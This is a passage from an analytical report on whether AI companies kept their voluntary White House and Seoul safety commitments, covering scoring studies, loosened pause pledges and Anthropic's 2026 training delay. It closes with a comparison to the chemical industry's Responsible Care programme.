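| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 0 |

The default points inflate the scores of some of the weaker companies. Scale AI and Stability AI have the same total, but Scale AI received four points by default because it had no images to mark, while Stability AI, which makes image models, earned three for its work on marking images. Without the four marking indicators, the average for all signers falls from 53 to 47 percent.

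### Model weights

Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, but the paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, which mainly sells software built around other companies' models. Wang and colleagues don't believe it develops frontier models, so their table of its scores gives it all three points by default. Counting those points makes the average 22.9 percent, with ten companies at zero. The abstract leaves them out and reports 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. The text also leaves them out when it gives Palantir's overall score as 36.7 percent, although the company's individual scores add up to 46.7 percent.

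The published overall average also has a smaller discrepancy. It is given as 53.3 percent, which corresponds to 256 points out of 480, but the individual scores add up to 255, or 53.1 percent. These discrepancies do not change the ranking much.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting model weights, and Amazon and Google each earned one. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme for detecting insider threats. Other companies may have said nothing because details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security, because each of the three indicators was met publicly by at least one company. This seems right for basic facts, since a company gives little away by saying it has an insider-threat programme.

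But a zero here is weak evidence of neglect. MIT Technology Review reportedly found progress on security among the first signers, perhaps because companies told a journalist things they hadn't put in their own documents. The commitment also covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Meta and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of their main models, so it applies to those models only until release.

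### Early signers and Forum members

The July 2023 signers average 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the September signers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum average 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other companies. The two comparisons divide the companies in nearly the same way, because six of the seven July signers belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024 and none of the later signers did.

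Inflection is the only company that could help separate the two explanations, because it signed in July but never joined the Forum. It scored 36.7 percent, below the September average, which suggests that signing early isn't enough to predict a high score. But Inflection was a start-up founded in 2022 and presumably had fewer people to do the work or write about it, so its low score might have little to do with its absence from the Forum either.

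Forum membership also earned points directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a body that circulates sensitive information about risks. Leaving out those two indicators narrows the gap between members and non-members only from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of the gap must have other causes.

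Wang and colleagues doubt that the July signers scored higher because they had more time. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and the cut-off for evidence, so they suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. This is a selection effect, though not necessarily selection on care. The promises were written with developers of the most advanced models in mind, and they ask less relevant things of a company like Salesforce. (Early and late joiners also behaved differently in Climate Challenge, a US programme for electric utilities with better data.)

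The September terms were also broader, covering any model more powerful than the company's own best, while the July terms covered only models beyond the industry's frontier. On paper, a September signer with modest models had therefore promised more than a July signer with similar ones.

Wang and colleagues scored every company's flagship model, whether or not the July commitments covered it. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that the commitments probably didn't cover. Microsoft lost a point because Phi-4's technical report included no tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but this is weak evidence that the company broke its promise.

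Differences in disclosure may also explain much of the gap. All seven July signers and Salesforce had given some account of how they were meeting the commitments. These eight companies average 66.7 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for the other eight. Early signers, Forum members and companies that discuss their compliance are mostly the same companies, so 16 scores can't show which of these characteristics matter.

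### Silence, and credit for words

A company scores zero on an indicator if Wang and colleagues found no published evidence of the work, even if the company does it in private. Salesforce, for instance, had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything.

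Scores can also be too generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single public challenge in 2023. Salesforce had commissioned two external exercises but didn't get the point because it hadn't described them in enough detail.

OpenAI's first place is also open to question. Wang and colleagues gave it both points for rewarding people who report flaws, because its programme covered problems with its models. But Transformer had reported in July 2024 that the programme excluded such problems. OpenAI might have changed the rules later that year, but the paper cites the company's 2023 announcement. If OpenAI lost both points, it would fall to 76.7 percent, behind Anthropic.

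Wang and colleagues also did not deduct points for conduct that contradicted a promise. Meta earned the child-protection point for its work with two specialist organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They excluded leaks and press reports, so the whistleblower's account of OpenAI's rushed GPT-4o tests couldn't count against its red-teaming score. They argue that using only companies' own publications is fairer, since each company then controls its score by deciding what to publish. This rule is reasonable for comparing disclosure, but it favours companies that describe their work well.

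The high scorers may be more careful. Publishing detailed safety test results usually requires running the test, and the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too wide to be only a matter of presentation. But OpenAI's 83.3 percent is the share of indicators for which it had published enough evidence, not the share of promises it kept.

### No non-signers, and no earlier scores

The study includes only companies that signed, so it can't show whether signers behaved better than companies that didn't. In the earlier example of selection and effect, it gives only the signers' 70. The most obvious comparison would have been xAI, and researchers could apply Wang and colleagues' indicators to it as easily as to Apple. FedScoop notes that nobody publicly identified xAI as a signer, and that it's unclear whether the White House asked it to sign.

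The study also has no scores from before the companies signed. This matters because some of the evidence is older than the commitments. Meta earned two of its 20 points for a climate partnership and a free course that it had described in 2022. Salesforce's child-protection point rests on a document from 2019. Signing can't have caused either company to start these programmes, though it might have helped keep them going.

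A researcher could set a rough baseline by scoring each company on the same 30 questions, using only what it had published by June 2023. If OpenAI already satisfied 20 of them, signing could account for at most five of its 25 points, unless it would otherwise have dropped some earlier practices. The increase would usually be an upper estimate of the effect of signing, because companies were releasing more powerful models and had other reasons to test and write about them. Scoring non-signers at both dates would help remove that general trend.

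So far, the evidence that signing changed anything is mostly indirect. In FedScoop's assessment, the commitments at least pushed companies to be open about their progress, as shown by updates from Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024, but companies would probably have worked on many of these issues anyway. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute called the promises broad and not "game-changing".

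After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signers whether they would stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. OpenAI and Amazon gave general statements about working with the government, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia gave the clearest assurances but average only 41 percent in Wang and colleagues' scores, so these assurances, which were easy to give, didn't identify the best performers. Anthropic and Microsoft's refusal to comment is weak evidence that they planned to change course, since companies have other reasons not to comment on a new president's policies.

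Repeating the scoring on later evidence could still test whether government pressure had been holding companies to their promises. FedScoop's experts expected the new administration to put less pressure on companies to be open. If that pressure had been keeping companies to their promises, some of them should score lower because they publish less. Higher scores would be harder to interpret, because new state laws and the Seoul commitments gave companies other reasons to publish.

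### Three changes to the design

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely their goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. A phrase such as "protecting children" could mean removing abuse material or limiting how young children use chatbots, and a company can choose the meaning that fits what it already does. More precise wording would also have prevented many of the two scorers' disagreements.

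They also want commitments to be tailored to the companies that make them. The White House gave the same eight promises to companies that train models and to companies that mostly build products on top of them, so some promises barely applied to some signers. They think a 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse did better, because Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations that reflected the platforms they ran. But tailoring could give companies more room to bargain for easy terms.

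Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments let the public check what companies do, for instance through a report six months after signing on what the company has done about each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to its actions. Such pages save outsiders a long search, but companies can overstate what they have done. Wang and colleagues rejected Meta's claim that it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, and Salesforce's claim to credit for a reward programme that didn't clearly cover its AI systems.

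They hope these reports would also clarify whether the commitments had changed what companies do. A report written after six months would probably not be enough to show that. The company would also need to publish, on the day it signs, which promised practices it already follows and which it already planned to introduce.

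## Whether signers kept the Seoul commitments, including when it became costly

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, set risk thresholds and halt any model whose risk stayed above them. Twelve of the 20 signers have published a framework. Few of these contain thresholds an outsider could check, and four leading companies have since loosened their promises to halt risky models.

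### Publishing a framework

The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signers nine days after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and six companies received an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published documents by then, so the Midas Project was judging the documents' contents as well as whether they existed.

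METR applied a simpler test by checking whether a company had published any framework for severe risks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 companies had done so by December 2025. Six signers had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the other two signers, IBM had published only a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung only a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

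The number of companies with a published framework has not risen since. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of the frameworks up to September 2026, all from the same 12 companies. Nvidia was the last of them to publish its first framework, on 17 February 2025. No signer that missed the deadline by more than a week has published one.

Mistral may have written a safety framework privately, since signers of the EU Code's safety chapter have to give one to the EU's AI Office if they have a model the chapter covers. But at Seoul the companies promised to publish their frameworks.

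Companies' own reports are not a reliable guide to whether they kept their commitments. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, drawing partly on companies' survey answers, listed Z.ai as having published a framework and begun to carry it out. METR found no framework a month later, and neither did the institute in 2026. The same list described xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own account. But xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually report test results, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing those results.

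None of the three Chinese signers (01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai) has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes separate pledges that Chinese companies have made at home. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, and others joined an updated version in July 2025. The terms it quotes cover testing and repairs but don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop. A Chinese developer might reasonably care more about a pledge backed by its own government than about one made at a foreign summit, but that doesn't excuse the three companies that signed in Seoul, whether or not they also signed the domestic pledge.

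### The nearest thing to a before-and-after test

Three signers already had frameworks when they signed: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though Google DeepMind had published its own only days earlier.

The other 17 had none. Nine of them have published one since. Naver and Magic did so within two months of the summit, and the other seven (Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia) did so between 3 and 17 February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. Seven companies are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same two weeks by chance, so the timing is probably the clearest evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed something companies did.

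The commitments may mostly have led companies to publish safety frameworks sooner. California and the EU have since required frameworks from the largest developers, so Meta or Microsoft would presumably have had to write one within a year or so anyway. But legislators drafting those rules could point to a dozen existing frameworks, and might have found it harder to require a document that hardly any company had written. Smaller signers such as Cohere might never have published a framework without the commitments.

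There are too few non-signers for a proper comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, haven't published frameworks, which is consistent with signing having an effect, but no Chinese signer has published one either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that isn't among the 20 signers, did publish a framework, with Concordia AI, in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can restrict a model's further development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking abilities without publishing the results, so a company without a published framework may still be doing safety work.

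### What the frameworks commit companies to

Some companies met the deadline with frameworks that had no thresholds and no rule for stopping. METR checked the 12 frameworks for common elements in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger safeguards. Cohere's, Naver's and Nvidia's did not. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

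Companies often lacked different elements. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic had the reverse. By this count, only six of the 20 signers had put all the main parts of the Seoul promise in writing, with thresholds and both halting conditions. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

METR recorded only whether an element was present. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure quality in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A criterion scores 0 percent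 if the company doesn't mention it and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. Wording also affects the score, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher scored each area first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, Microsoft and Amazon 18 each, xAI and Nvidia 16 each, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so an unreachable standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

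Combining these figures with the publication dates gives a rough comparison of the companies that acted before Seoul with those that didn't:

| Signers | Number | Published a framework | Had thresholds and both halting conditions | Average score of published frameworks (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the summit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 29 |
| Had none before the summit | 17 | 9 | 3 | 16 |

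The three companies that wrote a framework before promising one have written better ones than the companies that promised first. We would expect this if the three were already careful before they signed, but they also had more time to revise their frameworks. Google DeepMind, one of the three, doesn't fit the pattern well because it scored below G42 and Meta. It published its framework just before the summit, and counting it with the later group for that reason widens the gap in scores from 13 points to 17.

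The 17 companies that started without a framework gained about 8 points on average, if we count the eight that never published one as zero. That is an upper estimate of what signing added to their documents by 2025, since some might have written a framework anyway, and it doesn't measure their conduct.

Some of the scores should be read in light of the companies' circumstances. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that smaller companies may promise more because they don't expect to build a model dangerous enough for those promises to apply.

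All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on the second Seoul promise, which was to define how much risk is too much. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither gave a probability. If tests suggested a one in 1,000 chance that a model would help someone kill thousands of people, an outsider couldn't tell from OpenAI's definition whether that risk was tolerable. Nobody could therefore show that the company had broken its promise by releasing the model.

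Companies scored only a little better on their rules for stopping, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI sharing the highest score of 50 percent. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". METR, however, didn't credit xAI with any condition for halting development, so careful readers can disagree about whether a company has promised to stop.

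### Loosened promises to stop

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can compare the old and new texts:

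| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will pause training" if security falls short of what the model needs (May 2025) | Delay if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Required safeguards, with no exception for rivals' conduct (December 2023) | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without them (April 2025) |
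| Google DeepMind | No rule on weighing its own risk against rivals' (February 2025) | Risk relative to competitors' models can inform deployment decisions (September 2025) |
| Meta | "Do not release" a model at the high-risk threshold (February 2025) | "Deploy with mitigations" (April 2026) |

Meta's change is the easiest to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Under its new text, Meta can release a high-risk model only with strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Seoul signers promised not to deploy models whose risk they couldn't reduce enough, which still allows them to deploy a model with working safeguards. Meta also listed the change in its changelog.

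But Meta also changed its framework without announcing it. By late March 2025, less than two months after publication, it had replaced the file with one that carried the same version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, but Zhu found that the new file covered only models that exceed them. Under the new wording, a company catching up with its rivals could release a model as dangerous as theirs without applying the framework.

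Google DeepMind's promise was conditional from the start. In the version of its safety framework published a week before the Paris summit, the company warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Seven months later it loosened one of its thresholds, although its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". The old threshold referred to AI that substantially speeds up AI development, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new one made the comparison only with "historical rates".

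OpenAI announced its exception for rivals' conduct as one of 12 items in a changelog. The changelog omitted another change: OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and now says only that it may do so. But OpenAI retained its promise to halt development at its highest danger level until it has adequate safeguards.

### Anthropic's two retreats

Anthropic has changed its pause pledge twice since signing at Seoul. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Under the October 2024 version, written five months after the summit, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready.

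Zhu counts this as a weakening that Anthropic never identified in its account of the revision. In its changelog, Anthropic described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has a partial defence, because temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the missing ones. It also kept a duty to pause training if its security was inadequate and, in the most serious case, to delete the model's weights.

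Version 3.0 dropped these remaining duties in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding: for instance, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

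Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. In its view, if one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic thinks this could leave the world less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress (at the 2018 to 2024 rate) into a single year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, it must match their safety measures or wait.

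That leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It has to publish an assessment of the risk, and its board and a separate oversight trust have to approve if it relies on the argument that rivals would impose the risk anyway.

This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to halt, which had no exception for what rivals do. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could state publicly that a model poses a high risk in absolute terms and still release it. The clause allowing companies' approaches to evolve may cover a change of method or threshold, but it doesn't seem to permit dropping the halt itself. The same clause requires companies to be open about such changes and their reasons, and Anthropic has been unusually open about both.

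Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argues that the old pledge was never as firm as people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found such a clause in version 2.2, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, since the extra risk "attributable to us would be small".

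But by Anthropic's own account, that exception had not come into play. It writes that a situation in which one company pauses and others press on "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the promise before its rivals had done what the exception required. It may have been wise to settle the matter early rather than in the middle of a crisis. Even so, a sceptic about voluntary commitments would have predicted that the company would keep its most demanding promise only until it expected to have to make sacrifices for it.

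Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much by making this change. In the institute's next ranking, it kept its C+ overall grade from winter 2025 and received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. These grades would give another company little reason to avoid a similar change.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of data.) Anthropic's new policy did not clearly require the delay, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14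 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

The Future of Life Institute notes that earlier in the year Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. No company committed to going first, but Anthropic went first in November, though for weeks rather than indefinitely.

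Outside forecasters expect the training delay to have little effect on risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because other companies haven't stopped, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the January run can use better methods than one started in November.

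The delay also looks short enough for the leading country to stay ahead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Six weeks is between about a sixth and a third of that lead. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need about a year to catch up. Anthropic's American competitors are much closer to it than that, so Anthropic risks more than the country does. The pause on releases may well cost Anthropic more than the training delay, because the company gives up sales of products that already exist.

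How much a delay improves safety depends partly on how the company uses the computing power it frees. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes a pause in which all of that computing power serves customers from one in which capabilities research stops and safety research gets the extra. Anthropic's delay fits neither description, since only the large training run has stopped. If most of the freed computing power went to smaller capability experiments, the six-week delay would achieve little. If it went to the security and alignment work that Amodei gave as the reason, the delay could improve safety more than the forecast of two to three days suggests, because that forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared the company is for them.

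In February Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, so it is hard to credit its November pause to anything it had signed. Its leaders' judgement seems to have mattered more than the text of its commitments, which favours the view that signing identifies careful companies over the view that it binds them. A defender of commitments could answer that planning for pauses since 2023 made it easier for Anthropic to carry one out. Both explanations could be true, and a single pause isn't enough to show how much each mattered.

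### Weak commitment or honest updating

Companies wrote the early frameworks before anyone had used one, so some revisions were bound to follow. A company that never revised would be keeping rules it knew to be mistaken. But a company escaping an inconvenient promise would also call its revision an update, so readers can't tell from that word why a company changed its framework.

Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and found 306 existing commitments that had changed in substance. In 75 percent of these cases, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Anthropic's change to version 3.0 was among the most lopsided, weakening 56 commitments and strengthening four. This pattern is one clue that companies were not only learning from experience, since we might then expect them to tighten some commitments as well as loosen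 others.

The 75 percent figure depends on how changes are counted. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and leaving out these mixed cases lowers the share to 70 percent. The companies also added 173 commitments to their frameworks, which the 75 percent figure leaves out. Anthropic, for instance, now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakened commitments would make up 48 percent of all the changes, but that is too generous because it gives a promise to publish a report the same weight as a promise to halt.

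Not all revisions weaken commitments overall. In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened. Even if most revisions did loosen commitments, that wouldn't necessarily show bad faith, because companies may have initially promised more than anyone could deliver.

A company that is updating in good faith also has little reason to hide the changes. In their own accounts of their revisions, companies did not mention 30 percent of substantive changes, and for another 34 percent they named the general area without making clear what had changed or in which direction. These figures leave out xAI, which explained none of its revisions. Companies omitted or only vaguely described 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. They omitted the two kinds about equally often (33 and 30 percent),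 so most of the difference comes from vague descriptions.

Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, including those immediately before and after version 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. That version was rewritten from scratch, so a comparison may not be very readable, and Anthropic did explain the main change at length. But its account didn't mention 27 of the 86 changes that Zhu identified, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

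Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide the changes, since the people who write a changelog may just describe what they were working on. The coding also has limits. An AI model from Anthropic's Claude family coded the commitments first, and Zhu settled the doubtful cases, but no second person coded them independently. Other AI models mostly agreed on which commitments had weakened, but agreed less on how clearly companies had announced the changes.

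A company's later behaviour should be better evidence of its motives than its wording. Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because of its rivals' conduct. If that is the real reason, it should restore the promise once binding rules or a verified agreement hold its rivals to the same standard, and it should press for such rules even when they would cost it money. If it then gave a new reason for not restoring the promise, the original reason would look like an excuse.

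An outside reviewer could also test whether the old promises would have made any difference by checking each major model a Seoul signer releases against both the company's February 2025 framework and its current one. If the model passes both, loosening the framework has had no effect so far. If the old framework would have blocked the release, the revision spared the company from having to hold the model back. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, and that review could include this comparison.

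xAI's case comes close to testing whether a signer keeps its commitments when they become costly. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August, xAI published its final framework without the thresholds and did not explain why. The thresholds were only ever in a draft, and xAI may have concluded that the tests were poor measures of danger. But it removed them a month after releasing a model that had exceeded them, and it gave outsiders no reason to think it did so for anything other than convenience.

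## What Responsible Care did to chemical companies' pollution

There is much better data on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme than on the AI commitments, because US chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions from 1987, two years before the programme began, whether or not their owners belonged to it. Researchers have used these reports to estimate what members would have emitted if they had not joined. They found no sign that joining reduced pollution on average and some signs that it increased pollution, although joining may have prevented accidents.

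### How companies came to belong

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, required its members to follow Responsible Care's six codes. These covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, the safe use of products and relations with neighbours. The codes set no emission targets, and the association expelled no members in the first ten years. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far an industry body can punish its members. The association relied more on embarrassing companies, for instance by revealing a company's poor progress in a closed meeting of chief executives.

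Companies therefore had to accept or refuse the programme together with membership of an association that also lobbied and ran publicity for them. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data for 1988 to 2001, from *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, about 89 percent of members' plants had owners that already belonged to the association before the programme existed. These companies could have left to avoid the new codes, but they hadn't joined to prove that they were careful. An AI company can usually sign one set of commitments and decline the next, so its signature should be better evidence of its attitude to those promises than a chemical company's membership was.

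Members still had larger plants than other chemical companies, with an average of 264 employees compared with 102, and their plants emitted about three times as much toxicity-weighted pollution per employee.

### Why King and Lenox got two answers

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on how large an accidental spill must be to trigger emergency reporting under US law. The threshold is one pound for highly toxic chemicals such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and sector, and scored the plant on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

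In their first model, which adjusts for size, sector and similar factors, members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The model also doesn't show whether membership slowed companies' improvement or slow improvers happened to be members.

The second model uses firm fixed effects, so it compares each company with itself. Suppose company A is a member throughout and improves by 2 points every year, while company B never joins and improves by 3. The first model would attribute the 1-point gap to membership, but the second would not, because neither company changed its status. In the second model, evidence about membership comes only from companies that joined or left, whose years inside the programme can be compared with their years outside it.

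Few companies switched membership status. The programme included 130 of the companies in the study in 1990 and 160 in 1996. With so few switches, the second model showed no statistically significant effect of membership. At company level, the estimated effect grew from 0.045 to 0.070 points, but its standard error nearly tripled. At plant level, the estimate shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. The second model is weak evidence that membership made no difference, mainly because so few companies switched.

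King and Lenox also compared progress before and after the programme began, which lets them include founding members as well as companies that switched membership status. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2 points. The difference remains statistically significant when the model compares each company with itself, because founding members have data from before and after 1990.

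King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have reduced pollution even without its members improving any faster. It may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. Members may also have already made the cheapest cuts. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had nothing to do with membership.

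### Using a company's other plants

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's two main objections to this work were that the fixed-effects result depended on the few plants whose status changed and that some plant-size figures were unreliable. King and Lenox had estimated size in earlier years partly from a production ratio that companies reported inconsistently to the government. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

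Their own study covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't, they relied on the fact that a company joins as a whole but each plant has its own pollution. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the programme's pollution code then costs Dow less to follow, so Dow is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

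Researchers can therefore look at how a plant's pollution varies with factors outside the plant that pushed its owner towards joining. For each plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured how much of the pollution at the company's other plants came under strict federal air rules, how dirty those plants' industries were, and what their neighbourhoods were like. Economists call such measures instruments because they affect whether a plant is in the programme but shouldn't otherwise affect its pollution.

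The method fails if a company copies cleaner technology from one plant to another. In the Dow example, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner because of technology copied from New Jersey, and the programme would wrongly get the credit. But that error would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't easily explain the finding of no benefit.

Companies with one plant have no other plants to measure, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used the company's membership in the previous year, whether it belonged to the association before the programme began, and how many other plants in the same line of business took part. These instruments are less convincing, because a company's past membership could reflect lasting habits that also affect its pollution. But the results were similar in both samples.

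Before any correction for selection, membership was associated with roughly 24 percent more air pollution per employee, controlling for plant size, the previous year's pollution and other factors. After the correction, the estimate fell to 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. About 19 of the 24 points therefore came from which companies joined rather than from the effect of joining. Even a 2 percent reduction would be small for a programme with more than 100 required practices.

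When they estimated the effect separately for different periods, some estimates showed members' plants polluting 7 to 9 percent more per employee than comparable plants. Average pollution across all plants was falling by about 6 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled more than a year's reduction. These increases are weak evidence of harm because they were significant only at the 10 percent level, and other periods showed smaller increases. But in a later study of 3,278 plants, the same researchers estimated an average increase of 15.1 percent. The size of the harm is uncertain, and neither set of estimates shows an average benefit.

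Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that the programme significantly reduced pollution at only about 1 percent of participating plants. They also calculated that if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined, pollution per employee would have risen significantly at 377 and fallen significantly at 17. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to benefit, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members.

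Pollution per employee is an imperfect measure because it rises when a plant replaces workers with machines, even if the plant pollutes the same amount. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore repeated the analysis with total pollution and again found no reduction.

### The misleading raw trend

Between 1990 and 2000, pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at member companies and by 2.6 percent a year at non-members. After ten years at those rates, members would be at 28 percent of their starting level and non-members at 77 percent. Taken alone, these trends would suggest that the programme was a great success.

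Part of the explanation may be that a few very dirty plants dominate the average. Suppose a group has one plant that emits 1,000 units and nine that emit 10 each. If the dirty plant halves its emissions and the others each raise theirs by a tenth, the average falls by 45 percent even though nine of the ten plants got worse. The real data were also very uneven, with a standard deviation roughly ten times the mean.

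Members also had more pollution to cut than non-members, and federal rules required plants with large emissions of hazardous air pollutants to install better controls whether or not they belonged to the programme. A company facing those rules had less to lose by joining a programme that asked for similar reductions, and it could have counted the legally required cuts as progress under Responsible Care.

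### Accidents

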